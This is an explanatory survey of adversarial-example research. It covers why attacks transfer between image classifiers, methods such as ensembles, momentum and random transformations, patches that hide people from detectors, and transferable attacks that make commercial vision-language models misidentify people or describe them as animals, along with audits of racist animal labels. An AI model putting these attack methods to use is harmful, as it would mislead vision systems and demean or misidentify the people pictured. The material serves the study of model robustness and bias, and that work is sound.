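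Two models can both be vulnerable without sharing the same weaknesses. Tramèr and colleagues trained a linear model and a slightly more complex one to distinguish 3s from 7s, and attacks transferred between them more than 60% of the time. They then added a marker to two central pixels of every picture, with opposite signs in the 3s and the same sign in the 7s. Only the more complex model could use this clue, which it came to depend on. Small changes could still fool both models, but an attack on one no longer worked on the other. Vulnerability alone therefore doesn't explain why models have similar boundaries; they must also have learned the same clues.

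### Clues that people don't notice

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that many of these shared clues are real but invisible to people. They call any number computed from an image a feature, and consider it useful if it tends to go with the correct label. With two labels written as $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature $f$ is useful if

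$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,]\ge\rho>0$$

and robust if it stays useful after the worst permitted change:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\,y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0$$

The outline of a long neck would be a robust feature of giraffes, meaning one that an attacker can't reverse by changing each pixel slightly. A faint pattern in the texture of giraffe photographs could also help a classifier recognize them, even if small pixel changes can reverse it. The classifier uses both features because it is trained only to give correct labels. A second classifier trained on similar photographs will probably learn the same faint pattern, and an attack that adds it to a picture of a person will then push both classifiers towards "giraffe".

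To test whether such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues trained a classifier on pictures that all looked mislabelled:

1. They took a picture, say of a dog, and picked another label, say "cat".
2. They made a small targeted change so that an ordinary classifier labelled the picture "cat". To a person, it still showed a dog.
3. They stored the altered picture with the label "cat" and repeated this for the whole training set.
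4. They trained a new classifier on these pictures alone and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled ones.

The new classifier reached good accuracy on real pictures, and could label real cats without ever having seen a correctly labelled cat. It would have learned nothing useful if the small changes were meaningless noise that happened to fool one model, so they must have contained information that also exists in ordinary pictures of cats.

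Ilyas and colleagues chose the new labels in two ways. In one version they drew them at random, so a picture's visible content was almost no help in predicting its label. In the other they used a fixed rule, such as relabeling every dog as "cat". The fixed rule is the harder test, because a classifier that learned from visible shapes would label real dogs "cat".

In a related experiment, researchers rebuilt the training pictures to contain mainly the features used by a classifier already trained to resist attacks. Ordinary training on these pictures produced a classifier that also resisted attacks fairly well. When they used an ordinary classifier's features instead, the new classifier was accurate but had almost no resistance. Both results held for networks of a different design from the one used to make the pictures, so they weren't simply due to one model's quirks.

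Not every attack works this way. Ilyas and colleagues cite a counterexample by Nakkiran, who built adversarial examples that do not use such features. A new classifier trained on them learns nothing that applies to real pictures. Their theory therefore explains many adversarial examples, but some may be plain flaws in one model. Goh objects that, under their definition, a useful but fragile feature could be a mixture of a robust feature and worthless noise, with no hidden clue in it. Ilyas and colleagues accept that their formulas allow this, but reply that a classifier trained on such mixtures would not have done well on real pictures. The reply is convincing for the attacks they tested. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) names a competing cause, superposition, which means that a network stores more features than it has units, so the features overlap.

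Attacks built on a single surrogate model almost never made other models answer "zebra", although the theory seems to predict that they would, since the attack adds real "zebra" clues to the photograph. The most likely explanation is that a search on one model uses whatever works on that model, which includes some clues that other models share and many quirks that they don't. The shared clues are enough to stop other models from giving the correct label but too weak to put "zebra" ahead of 999 other labels. If so, an attacker can improve transfer by making the quirks harder to use.

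### How attackers improve transfer

The most direct way is to attack several surrogates at once. Liu and colleagues averaged the probabilities that $k$ classifiers gave to the chosen label $t$ and minimised

$$-\log\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{k}\alpha_i\,p_i(t\mid x+\delta)\Big)$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the weight of classifier $i$. A quirk of one classifier does little for the average. With four surrogates, the fifth classifier gave the chosen label to between 11% and 46% of the images, compared with 4% at best for one surrogate. The lowest figure was for GoogLeNet, which had no close relative among the surrogates, and the three highest were for ResNets, each attacked with the help of two others. In untargeted attacks, the fifth classifier labelled no more than 6% of the images correctly. On Clarifai, labels close to the target rose from 2% to 18%.

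Random transformations have a similar effect with only one surrogate. At each step, the attacker resizes, shifts, warps or cuts up the image and averages the gradients over several altered copies. Makers of adversarial clothing do this so that a print still works when the view varies. Here it is meant to imitate other models, which may rely on different parts of the picture, and to discard changes that work only at one exact position.

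Attackers also keep a running average of past gradients, called momentum:

$$g_{k+1}=\mu\,g_k+\frac{\nabla_x L}{\lVert\nabla_x L\rVert_1}$$

They then follow the signs of $g_{k+1}$ instead of the latest gradient, where $\mu$ sets how much of the earlier gradients to keep. This smooths out directions that help for only one step. Universal perturbations tend to transfer for a similar reason, since a pattern that has to work on thousands of photographs can't depend on the details of one. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that their universal perturbations also fooled other ImageNet classifiers.

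*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, February 2026) compared more than 100 such methods under the same conditions. The tests used 1,000 photographs and limited the change to each color value to 16 out of 255. In most tests, the attacks were built on ResNet-50. The basic many-step attack fooled ResNet-50 almost every time but VGG-16 only 37% of the time. An attack with a single large step fooled ResNet-50 49% of the time and VGG-16 55% of the time. The extra steps had mostly fitted the attack to ResNet-50. Adding momentum to the many-step attack raised its success rate on VGG-16 to 58%.

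Methods that use random transformations did far better. The table shows results for four of them against VGG-16, a convolutional network like the surrogate, and ViT, a transformer that divides the image into squares and compares them with one another.

| Method | VGG-16, any wrong label | VGG-16, chosen label | ViT, any wrong label | ViT, chosen label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2T: learns which transformations to combine | 95% | 81% | 63% | 42% |
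| OPS: transformations plus random noise | 99% | 20% | 91% | 13% |
| BSR: shuffles and rotates blocks | 97% | 27% | 54% | 4% |
| DeCoWA: warps the image | 99% | 21% | 60% | 7% |

OPS has the best untargeted results, but L2T is four times as likely as OPS to produce the chosen label on VGG-16. Producing a chosen label also takes more computation, since the targeted attacks ran for 300 steps and the untargeted ones for 10. The untargeted figures are slightly inflated because they include photographs that a model would have got wrong anyway.

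The choice of loss also affects how often an attack transfers. When the attack directly raised the logit of the chosen label, VGG-16 gave that label in 23% of cases. With clean feature mixup, it did so in 54%. This method blends the surrogate's internal response to the altered image with its responses to ordinary pictures, which adds interference that the attack must overcome.

When an attack is built on several surrogate models, the choice of models may matter more than their number. Wang and colleagues used a basic attack on four convolutional networks together. ViT, which is a transformer, mislabeled 32% of the resulting images but gave none of them the chosen label. Liu and colleagues had success with ensembles, but their attacks were built on convolutional networks and tested on another convolutional network.

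Wang and colleagues warn that many published improvements are smaller than they look. Several methods did no better than older ones that their inventors hadn't compared them with. They also advise saving the altered images as ordinary files before testing, because a real attacker has to submit a file, and saving it rounds the pixel values, which can weaken the attack.

### A pattern made for one detector meets another

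The examples so far involve classifiers and invisible changes. For clothing, the best case to study is Universal Physical Camouflage, a set of patterns that Huang and colleagues designed to make detectors label people "dog" or "bird". They made some of the patterns using a Faster R-CNN detector with a VGG-16 backbone and others using one with a ResNet-101 backbone. The backbone is the part of a detector that turns pixels into features before the rest of the network looks for objects. They then tested the patterns on other detectors, using computer-generated images of people walking. The table gives the share of images in which each detector still labelled the person correctly.

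| Detector tested | No pattern | Pattern made on VGG-16 version | Pattern made on ResNet-101 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, VGG-16 | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-101 | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.06 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| SSD, VGG-16 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| YOLOv2 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| YOLOv3 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

The pattern made on the VGG-16 version of the detector reduced the rate of correct labels on that version to 0.04, or one image in 25. Replacing only the backbone raised the rate to 0.78, even though both versions had learned from the same photographs. On YOLOv3, which has a different design and different training data, the rate was 0.69. A person wearing this pattern would therefore still be recognised in most images if the camera ran either of the other two detectors.

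Some of the transfer is real, since ordinary pictures worn in the same places left correct detection at 0.98 on the ResNet-101 version.

The attack also transferred better in one direction. The pattern made on ResNet-101 cut the VGG-16 version's score to 0.10, while the pattern made on VGG-16 only cut the ResNet-101 version's score to 0.78. Because the ResNet-101 version is harder to fool, the search may have had to find changes that work on more models, or the VGG-16 version may simply be easy to fool. The results for SSD don't settle this. SSD has a VGG-16 backbone, and the VGG-16 pattern worked well on it, but the ResNet-101 pattern worked nearly as well, and SSD missed a quarter of the people even without any pattern.

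Training data mattered even when the design stayed the same. A second Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-101 backbone, trained on fewer photographs, fell to 0.51 with the VGG-16 pattern, compared with 0.78 for the first.

The figures count only lost "person" labels, so at most 31% of the YOLOv3 images can have been labeled "dog" instead. If detectors behave at all like classifiers, the real share was much lower, because the attacker's chosen label is the part of an attack that transfers worst between models.

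In *Making an Invisibility Cloak*, Wu and colleagues ran a broader comparison with patches that hide people. They digitally placed each patch on people in photographs and measured average precision for "person" on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Patch | Faster R-CNN (ResNet-50) | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82 | 64 | 82 |
| Plain grey | 50 | 48 | 66 |
| Made on Faster R-CNN | 24 | 23 | 40 |
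| Made on YOLOv2 | 22 | 11 | 18 |
| Made on YOLOv3 | 32 | 20 | 18 |

The YOLOv2 patch worked on Faster R-CNN at least as well as Faster R-CNN's own patch, but that patch was much weaker on YOLOv3. The grey row is a control for covering part of the body. Covering the body accounts for about half of the damage that the YOLOv2 patch did to Faster R-CNN, so only the other half is due to transfer.

Training a patch on several detectors at once didn't beat training it on the best single surrogate. A patch trained on YOLOv2, YOLOv3 and a version of Faster R-CNN together left YOLOv3 with a score of 30, compared with 18 for the patch trained on YOLOv2 alone. A patch can hold only a limited amount of detail, and compromising between three detectors may leave too little to fool each one well.

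Attacks transferred even less well between models when printed on real fabric. Sweatshirts with patterns built to fool YOLOv2 hid their wearers from it about half the time but did not work well on other detectors. A printed poster of the YOLOv2 pattern did poorly when held upside down, which suggests that the pattern exploits something specific that the detector has learned.

In one test, Wu and colleagues put a patch designed to suppress "person" on other kinds of object, and it suppressed detection of nearly all of them. Average precision fell from 85 to 2 for dogs and from 85 to 8 for horses, while a grey patch reduced it to 7 and 23. A pattern that weakens a detector's response to objects in general may transfer well between models, but it also makes the label "dog" less likely.

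### A label can't transfer to a model that lacks it

Even if features transfer perfectly, an attack can produce a given animal label only if the other model's list includes it. An attack built on an ImageNet classifier with the target "zebra" could produce "zebra" on a COCO detector, since both lists include it. With the target "badger", it could at most produce the COCO label that responds most strongly to the same features, perhaps "bear" or "dog". A detector trained only to find pedestrians has "person" as its single label, so the same attack can at most hide someone from it. Thys and colleagues' teddy-bear patch has this limitation.

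The Clarifai test shows that an attack's target can transfer to a model with different labels. Clarifai's labels differed from ImageNet's, so exact matches were often impossible. It returned "ornithology", "avian", "beak", "wing" and "feather" for an image of a monkey altered towards "bee eater", a kind of bird. For an image of a woman in a swimsuit altered towards "amphibian", here meaning an amphibious vehicle, it returned "transportation system" and "vehicle", but also "man". A rough idea of the target transferred in both cases, though some sign of a person remained in the second. Transfer to commercial chatbots, which can answer in any words, depends less on matching label lists.

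### People as the second model

People also learn to recognise animals from examples, so researchers have asked whether attacks transfer to humans. Elsayed and colleagues tested this in 2018 with images built on an ensemble of ten classifiers. They gave each classifier an extra first layer that imitated the eye's sharp central vision and blurrier edges. Participants saw a picture for about 60 to 70 milliseconds, followed by a burst of visual noise that cut short processing, and then chose between two labels such as "cat" and "dog".

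Changing pixel values by up to 32 on a 255-step scale made people choose the wrong label more often. The same changes flipped upside down caused fewer errors, so the loss of picture quality can't explain the whole effect. When the picture showed neither of the two options, the changes shifted people's guesses towards the label the attack targeted. With unlimited time, people could still label the altered animals correctly.

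A 2023 study led by Google DeepMind let participants look for as long as they wanted at two versions of the same photograph, side by side. For example, they saw a vase altered towards "cat" and the same vase altered towards "truck", and had to say which looked more like a cat. They chose the version altered towards "cat" reliably more often than the 50% expected if the changes had no effect, even when no pixel value had changed by more than 2 steps out of 255.

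The forced choice makes this test very sensitive. A slight leaning toward "cat" is enough to move the average above 50%, even if nobody believes the vase is a cat. A classifier, by contrast, may label a similar image "cat" with near certainty.

People can also often tell how a machine will label an image. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which participants guessed which label a computer had given to an adversarial image. For most of the images, they picked the right label well above chance. The participants had to think like a machine, so the result doesn't show that they see what the machine sees. Together with the forced choices, though, it suggests that some of the features in Ilyas and colleagues' theory are at least partly visible to people. Human vision may register these features faintly but normally override them.

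## Can today's vision-language models be made to see an animal in a photo of a person?

Attackers can make CLIP, an openly available model that compares images with text, label photographs of people as animals. Similar attacks make commercial vision-language models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini describe things that aren't in the picture. None of the 2026 tests of those commercial models reports how often an attack makes them label a photograph of a person as an animal.

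### How CLIP labels an image

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder. Both produce embeddings of the same length, so software can compare a photograph directly with a sentence. CLIP learned from 400 million image-text pairs, according to *ATAC* (2025). Training moved each image's embedding closer to that of its own text and further from those of other texts.

To label a photograph, the user writes a phrase for each possible label, such as "a photo of a zebra". CLIP picks the phrase whose embedding is most similar to the image's:

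$$p_i=\frac{\exp\big(\cos(f_x,t_i)/T\big)}{\sum_j\exp\big(\cos(f_x,t_j)/T\big)}$$

Here $f_x$ is the embedding of the image and $t_i$ is that of phrase $i$. This is the softmax function again, with similarities in place of logits. The temperature $T$ is a small number that magnifies the differences between them. An invented example with $T$ = 0.01 shows how little has to change:

| Photograph of a man | person | zebra | giraffe |
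|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.25 → 98% | 0.21 → 2% | 0.20 → 1% |
| Altered | 0.22 → 5% | 0.25 → 94% | 0.21 → 2% |

No similarity moved by more than 0.04, yet the label changed from "person" to "zebra" with high confidence.

Because the labels are now just text, a user can add "badger" by typing a phrase, whereas an ordinary classifier would need new training. The user's choice of phrases also determines which errors are possible. If the user leaves "person" off the list in this example, CLIP labels the unaltered photograph "zebra" with 73% confidence, because the photograph is slightly closer to "zebra" than to "giraffe" and the probabilities must add up to 100%.

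A chatbot that accepts images doesn't need a list. Its image encoder, which in many models is a version of CLIP, passes embeddings to a language model, which writes the answer. The language model never receives the pixels, so an attacker who controls the embeddings largely controls what it describes. The encoder is also the smaller part, with between 1.6% and 18% of the parameters in the four open models that Zini and colleagues attacked. By attacking only the encoder, they got one of the models, Granite-Vision, to describe a military tank as an ambulance.

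### Moving an image towards a new meaning

As in the white-box attack on Qwen3-VL, the attacker changes a photograph until its embedding resembles that of a target, for example a picture of a zebra. With $k$ public image encoders $f_1,\dots,f_k$ as surrogates, the problem is

$$\max_{x}\ \sum_{j=1}^{k}\cos\big(f_j(x),\,f_j(x_{\text{target}})\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad |x_i-x_{\text{source},i}|\le\varepsilon\ \text{ for every } i$$

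PGD solves this the same way as for classifiers. To target a phrase instead of a picture, the attacker replaces $f_j(x_{\text{target}})$ with the phrase's embedding.

Attacks work better when the target is a picture rather than a phrase. In *SGHA-Attack*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) compared the two on open models that the attack wasn't built on, with ε = 8/255. On BLIP-2, the altered image produced the intended description in 71% of cases when the target was a phrase and 83% when it was a picture made from that phrase. On LLaVA, the rates were 28% and 61%. A picture probably helps because it is closer to what an image encoder normally responds to.

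A single picture shows only one zebra from one angle, so the search may match details specific to that picture. Wang and colleagues therefore have an image generator draw many versions of the target phrase, keep the five that CLIP scores as closest to it, and use a weighted mixture of them as the target. They also match the encoder's intermediate layers as well as its final output. This raised the rate on LLaVA to 96%.

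Other attacks have no particular target. The attack in *Towards Highly Transferable Vision-Language Attack via Semantic-Augmented Dynamic Contrastive Interaction* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) pushes an image away from its own captions and towards randomly chosen captions of other images. This can stop a model from matching a photo of a man with the word "man", but any match with an animal instead would be by chance.

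### Photographs of public figures

The most relevant results for commercial models involve models mistaking one person for another. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) took photographs of ten celebrities, including Beyoncé, Jackie Chan and Donald Trump. They made nine altered versions of each photograph, one targeting each of the other celebrities, for a total of 90 images. To make the alterations, they ran PGD for 15,000 steps on a group of public CLIP models, with ε = 8/255. They had no access to the commercial models' internal parameters. They then asked four models who was in each picture.

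| Model | Named the attacker's chosen person | Failed to name the real person |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.2 | 54% | 96% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 49% | 88% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 96% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 22% | 84% |

As with classifiers, it was much easier to remove the right answer than to produce a chosen one. But attacks built on a group of surrogate models made commercial products give the chosen identity in a fifth to a half of cases, while attacks built on a single surrogate had almost never made other ImageNet classifiers give a chosen label.

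Zhang and colleagues excluded GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 because both decline to identify people in photographs. That refusal restricts what the models answer and doesn't show that they resist the attack. In another test, the researchers altered a screenshot of a news article about the death of the South Korean actor Ahn Sung-ki to make its embedding resemble that of a picture of Elon Musk. Both models named Musk in every attempt, although the article's text named Ahn.

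They also showed Claude Opus 4.6 a computer-generated picture of a woman next to a copy altered towards a picture of a man. Claude described two people of different apparent genders. Grok 4.2 and ChatGPT also said the pictures showed different people. In this single demonstration, the attack changed how the models described a basic attribute of a person, with no name involved.

When the researchers asked which picture had been manipulated, all the models chose the right one because of its visible noise, but they still didn't connect it with the original.

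These attacks need larger pixel changes than attacks with full access to the model. With changes limited to ε = 4/255, the chosen identity almost never appeared. Under the same limit, but with access to the model's parameters, Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar fully replaced the main object in 38% of images on Qwen3-VL. At 8/255, the changes are sometimes hard to notice and sometimes plainly visible, especially in high-resolution pictures.

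Readable text in an image also makes the attack harder. When the researchers altered the photograph in a news article but not the text, the attack failed on every model. For medicine boxes with prominent lettering, they had to raise the perturbation budget to 32/255. A portrait with no lettering is therefore easier to attack than a photograph of someone in a shirt that says "POLICE".

It is hard to tell from these results whether "dog" would be an easier target than "Elon Musk". "Dog" might be easier because any breed would count, while a model has to distinguish Musk from every other man it can recognize. But two human faces have more in common than a face and a dog, and the attack worked better between celebrities of the same gender than between men and women.

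### How often do commercial models describe the target?

In one example from *SGHA-Attack*, GPT-4o described a photograph of a monkey as a baseball player about to pitch. This is the reverse of labelling a person as an animal, and the test images make it the more likely direction. Wang and colleagues took their original photographs from ImageNet, where about 40% of the labels are animals, and their targets from descriptions of COCO photographs, which often show people. In another example, Gemini 2.0 described a box as a person launching a kite.

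With ε = 16/255 and 300 steps, the intended description appeared for 79% of 100 images on GPT-4o, 67% on Gemini 2.0 and 26% on Claude 3.5. With ε = 8/255 and 100 steps, the rates fell to 20%, 8% and 3%. Because both settings changed, the drop can't be attributed to the smaller ε alone. In one case, Claude 3.5 detected the distortion, calling the picture "stylized or glitchy", but still reported the intended cat by a window.

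Those models are now old. The most recent commercial models in these studies appear in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, which introduces an attack called IAU-FOA. The attack matches the altered image's overall embedding to the target's. It also divides each image into ten groups of similar patches and pairs the groups across the two images, giving less weight to poor matches. It uses five public models as surrogates, 300 steps and ε = 16/255.

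The researchers tested it on 1,000 pairs of photographs per model and repeated the test on five newer models in August 2026. The table compares one newer model from each company with an earlier one.

| Company | Earlier model | Success | Newer model | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 70% | GPT-5.6 Sol | 61% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8 | 82% | Claude Opus 5 | 76% |
| Google | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78% | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 81% |

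The newer models in the table were at most slightly harder to fool. The choice of attack made a much larger difference. On six earlier commercial models, the average success rate at the same budget ranged from 0.1% for the weakest older method to 75% for IAU-FOA. A low success rate may therefore be due more to a weak attack than to a robust model.

Extra reasoning doesn't seem to help much either. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 with and without extended thinking. Their attack succeeded on 60% of 100 images with it and 64% without it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. This would be expected if the image encoder had already supplied the wrong content before the reasoning began.

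Their attack uses a chatbot's answers to decide where to change the picture. It covers one part of the image at a time and queries the chatbot about the image's contents, including with leading questions about the target. The parts that change the answers most when covered get more of the perturbation budget. One version queries an open model, Qwen3-VL, while the other sends about 121 questions per image to the commercial model under attack.

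### What counts as seeing the target

In most of these studies, the attacked model describes both the altered image and the target image. A second language model then rates how similar the descriptions are, from 0 to 1. IAU-FOA's success rates count every score of at least 0.5. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy accept 0.3, but also report how many of three keywords from the target appear in the description or follow from it. The version of their attack that questions the commercial model had these results:

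| Model | Similarity of at least 0.3 | At least one keyword | All three keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97% | 91% | 22% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 85% | 80% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 78% | 13% |

Human raters agreed with the automatic similarity judgements in 94% of 300 cases, so the scoring is reasonably consistent. However, neither the first column nor the last shows how often an animal appeared. Suppose the target is a photograph of zebras drinking at a lake, with the keywords "zebra", "drinking" and "lake". The answers "a boat on a lake" and "a zebra in a field" each match one keyword, but only the second mentions an animal, which would make it a complete success for this topic.

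Attacks succeed much less often under a stricter threshold. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) includes a test with a similarity threshold of 0.8, in which its attack succeeded in 54% of cases on GPT-4o but only 18% on GPT-5.4, 26% on Gemini 3.1 and 31% on Claude 4.7. IAU-FOA reached 67% on GPT-5.4 with a threshold of 0.5. The average similarity on GPT-5.4 was close in the two studies, 0.49 and 0.55, so the threshold probably explains most of the gap.

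The same attack on the same model can give very different results in different studies. FOA-Attack, the predecessor of IAU-FOA, succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 47% of cases in the IAU-FOA tests, but in only 20% in Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's tests, despite their looser threshold. On Gemini 3.5 Flash, it succeeded in 34% of cases in the IAU-FOA tests and 84% in Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's. The two teams used different surrogates, and one of them tested only 100 pairs, so comparisons within a study are much more trustworthy than comparisons between studies.

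### Person to animal: the direct tests

The attack closest to this question pastes altered company logos onto photographs. In *Wearable Logo, Silent Hijack*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) kept each logo's outline and searched for the colours, size and position that made CLIP choose a given label. The target labels included "elephant", "bear" and "horse", but also "umbrella". CLIP had 31 labels to choose from, and it chose "person" for each unaltered photograph of a person.

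On ordinary visible-light photographs, the attack made CLIP give the chosen label to 73% of the people in the LasHeR dataset and 91% in CrowdHuman. Random patches never produced that label. The attack needed only CLIP's score for each label, not its internal parameters, but it could obtain thousands of scores for every photograph.

CLIP may partly be correctly recognising the animals in the logos, as YOLO may be doing with Cap_able's knitwear. The search produced "elephant" with the Evernote logo, which is an elephant's head, "bear" with the Golden Bear logo, which shows a bear, and "horse" with Ferrari's, which shows a horse. One of the researchers' experiments supports this. In a sample from several datasets, they removed the pattern inside the logo, leaving the search just its outline, colours, size and position to use. Success on visible-light images fell only from 74% to 59%.

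The logo's outline doesn't fully explain the result, because an older patch attack that doesn't start from a logo still produced the chosen label for 44% of the people in LasHeR and 29% in CrowdHuman. A comparison with unaltered logos would better separate the effect of the outline from the effect of the changes made to it, but the baselines were random patches and older patch attacks.

The study also doesn't show that such a logo would work on clothing. The search designed a new logo for each photograph and tested it on that same photograph, without printing it. A real shirt would need one design that works from many angles. The success rates combine all the targets, so the share of people whom CLIP labelled as animals is unknown.

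Zhang and colleagues then showed the altered photographs to six open vision-language models that write captions, including LLaVA and BLIP-2. On average, 30% of the captions for visible-light images described the target as present in the scene. A language model graded the captions and excluded those that only mentioned a printed motif, so "a man with an elephant on his shirt" would not have counted. The 30% also covers photographs of subjects other than people, and the six models are much older than the commercial ones in the tests above.

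An attack that didn't target animal labels also produced them. *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes a patch for infrared cameras that moves an image's embedding away from its correct category without imitating any particular object. In the published examples, one version of CLIP labelled the unaltered images "person" with at least 96% confidence. With the patch, its answers included "zebra" at 92%, "giraffe" at 89% and "elephant" at 80%, as well as "frisbee" at 93%. These examples were selected, so they don't show how common the error is. Infrared images also look quite different from ordinary photographs.

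Getting a chatbot to make the same mistake in an otherwise accurate description is harder. Most attacks on commercial models change the model's description of the whole picture, so a man at a bus stop would become a zebra on a plain. To get "a zebra at a bus stop", the attacker has to change the man and preserve the rest. *V-Attack* (2025) found that earlier methods rarely managed this, even with only one object to change. It argues that this is because they alter the embedding of each image patch, which also contains information about the rest of the scene. V-Attack instead alters value features, a set of intermediate numbers that describes each patch more independently.

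These results make it likely that a current chatbot would describe some altered photographs of people as animals, at least at ε = 16/255 and when the attacker doesn't care about the background. The best attack succeeds on 56% to 81% of random image pairs against the five newest models, even though random pairs are a hard test. But the success rate for making these models see people as animals could be different, because the 56% to 81% figure counts partial matches and mixes all kinds of subjects, and the image encoders may represent people more strongly than they represent a lamp or a boat. None of these studies attacked GPT-6.1 Sol, though the logo study used it to grade captions.

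## Which people are labelled as animals, with and without an attack?

In most documented cases where software labelled people as animals without an attack, the people were Black and the labels were apes or monkeys. Much less is known about attacks, and no published study seems to have measured how much a photograph of someone from each group has to change before a model labels that person as an animal.

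### Google Photos, Nest and Facebook

On 28 June 2015, Jacky Alciné, a 22-year-old web developer, was looking through Google Photos, which had recently begun to sort users' pictures by content. The app had correctly labelled his brother's graduation, but it had labelled photographs of Alciné and a friend, who are both Black, "gorillas", according to WNYC's *Why Google 'Thought' This Black Woman Was a Gorilla* (2015). Google said it was "appalled and genuinely sorry", according to The Express Tribune's *Google apologises after photo app tags black couple as 'gorillas'* (2015). BBC's *Google apologises for Photos app's racist blunder* (2015) quotes Google executive Yonatan Zunger, who told Alciné that the error was "100% not OK".

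Google then stopped the app from labelling anything as a gorilla and promised to fix the underlying problem. Two former employees later told The New York Times that the company had trained the system on too few photographs of Black people and had asked too few employees to try the feature before its release (*Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple's*, 2023).

The newspaper also tested whether the label had come back. Its reporters loaded 44 pictures of people, animals and objects into several photo apps and searched for them by name. Google Photos found cats and kangaroos but none of the gorillas, baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans or monkeys in the collection. Apple Photos didn't find them either, though it did find a picture of a roll of Gorilla Tape by reading the text. Both apps could find lemurs, which are more distant relatives of humans. Amazon's app returned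 a mixture of primates for "gorilla", and Microsoft's found no animals at all.

Google Lens, which searches the web using a photograph, didn't label gorillas either, but it did show other photographs of them, so apparently the software could recognise the animal and Google was withholding the label. A spokesman said that the benefit of labelling monkeys and apes "does not outweigh the risk of harm". Margaret Mitchell, who co-founded Google's Ethical AI group and worked with the Photos team after the incident, supported removing the label, at least for a time, because few people need to search for gorillas. PetaPixel's *Google’s Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas* (2023) presents the restriction as Google limiting the service to avoid another offensive error.

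Removing a label changes the list of possible answers but not what the model has learned. If a photograph of a Black man used to score highest for "gorilla", the app now gives it the label with the next-highest score, which may be "person" or an incorrect label. Removing the label also prevents an attacker from making the app produce that particular word. This approach works best for software with a fixed list of labels, which a chatbot doesn't have.

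That difference matters for Google Photos today because Google announced in May 2024 that it would add its Gemini models to the app's search (Selier, 2024, *Ask Photos*). The newspaper's test predates that change, so it doesn't show how the app handles primates now. *Google PHOTOS*, an undated Museum of Failure page, says the block was still in place nearly a decade after the incident, but describes no test.

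A former Google employee told The New York Times that the company's Nest home-security camera also mistook some Black people for animals during internal testing, and that Google fixed the problem before customers had access to the product. The newspaper doesn't say which animals.

Facebook's best-known case began with a video the Daily Mail posted in June 2020, showing an encounter between a white man and a group of Black men. Boise State Public Radio's *Facebook Apologizes After Its AI Labels Black Men As 'Primates'* (2021) reports that Facebook asked people watching it whether they wanted to see more "videos about primates". The video had been online for over a year before the company apologised and switched the feature off. CBS News' *Facebook Apologizes for 'Primates' Label on Video of Black Men* reports that Facebook called the prompt "an unacceptable error" and promised to investigate.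 Neither report gives a cause. Image recognition seems the likely cause, but a system that recommends topics can also use text or viewing habits.

These incidents show that the error reached real products, but not how often it happened. Mitchell points out that with billions of users, even a fault that affects one person in a billion will be noticed. To measure the rate, researchers have to audit a model by running it on many photographs of people and counting the labels.

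### OpenAI's audit of CLIP

OpenAI published such an audit of its own model, CLIP. In *Evaluating CLIP*, Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues (2021) had the model label 10,000 photographs from FairFace, a collection of faces sorted by race, gender and age. They gave it 21 possible labels. Fourteen combined a race with a gender, four were non-human ("animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "orangutan") and three were related to crime ("thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person").

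CLIP gave 4.9% of the photographs a non-human label. The last column of the table gives the total for the two kinds of offensive label, which don't overlap because each photograph received only one label.

| FairFace category | Non-human label | Crime-related label | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 14.4% | 16.4% | 30.8% |
| Indian | 7.6% | 24.4% | 32.0% |
| White | 5.5% | 24.9% | 30.4% |
| Latino | 3.7% | 10.8% | 14.5% |
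| Middle Eastern | 2.0% | 19.7% | 21.7% |
| Southeast Asian | 1.9% | 4.4% | 6.3% |
| East Asian | 0.0% | 1.3% | 1.3% |

Black, Indian and white people received offensive labels about equally often, in roughly three photographs out of ten, but nearly half of the offensive labels for Black people were non-human, compared with fewer than a fifth for white people. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval for the share of photographs of Black people given non-human labels runs from about 13% to 16%.

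Young people were the other group at risk, with CLIP giving a non-human label to about 14% of those aged 20 or under. Agarwal and colleagues noticed that their list had no label for children, so they added "child" and ran the test again. The share with either kind of offensive label then fell from 29.5% to 14.7% among those aged 10 to 19, but only from 13.9% to 13.4% among people in their thirties.

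CLIP itself was the same in both runs. Many of the young people had no label that fitted them well, like the man whom CLIP labels "zebra" when "person" is missing from the list. Whoever writes the list can therefore cause or prevent many of these errors without changing the model.

The list doesn't explain the difference between racial groups as easily. It included "Black man" and "Black woman" as well as "white man" and "white woman", yet "gorilla" and the other non-human labels were assigned far more often to Black people. The percentages also don't predict the error rate of a real product, because few developers would put "gorilla" and "thief" on a list for sorting portraits. Agarwal and colleagues chose those words because they were likely to expose a problem.

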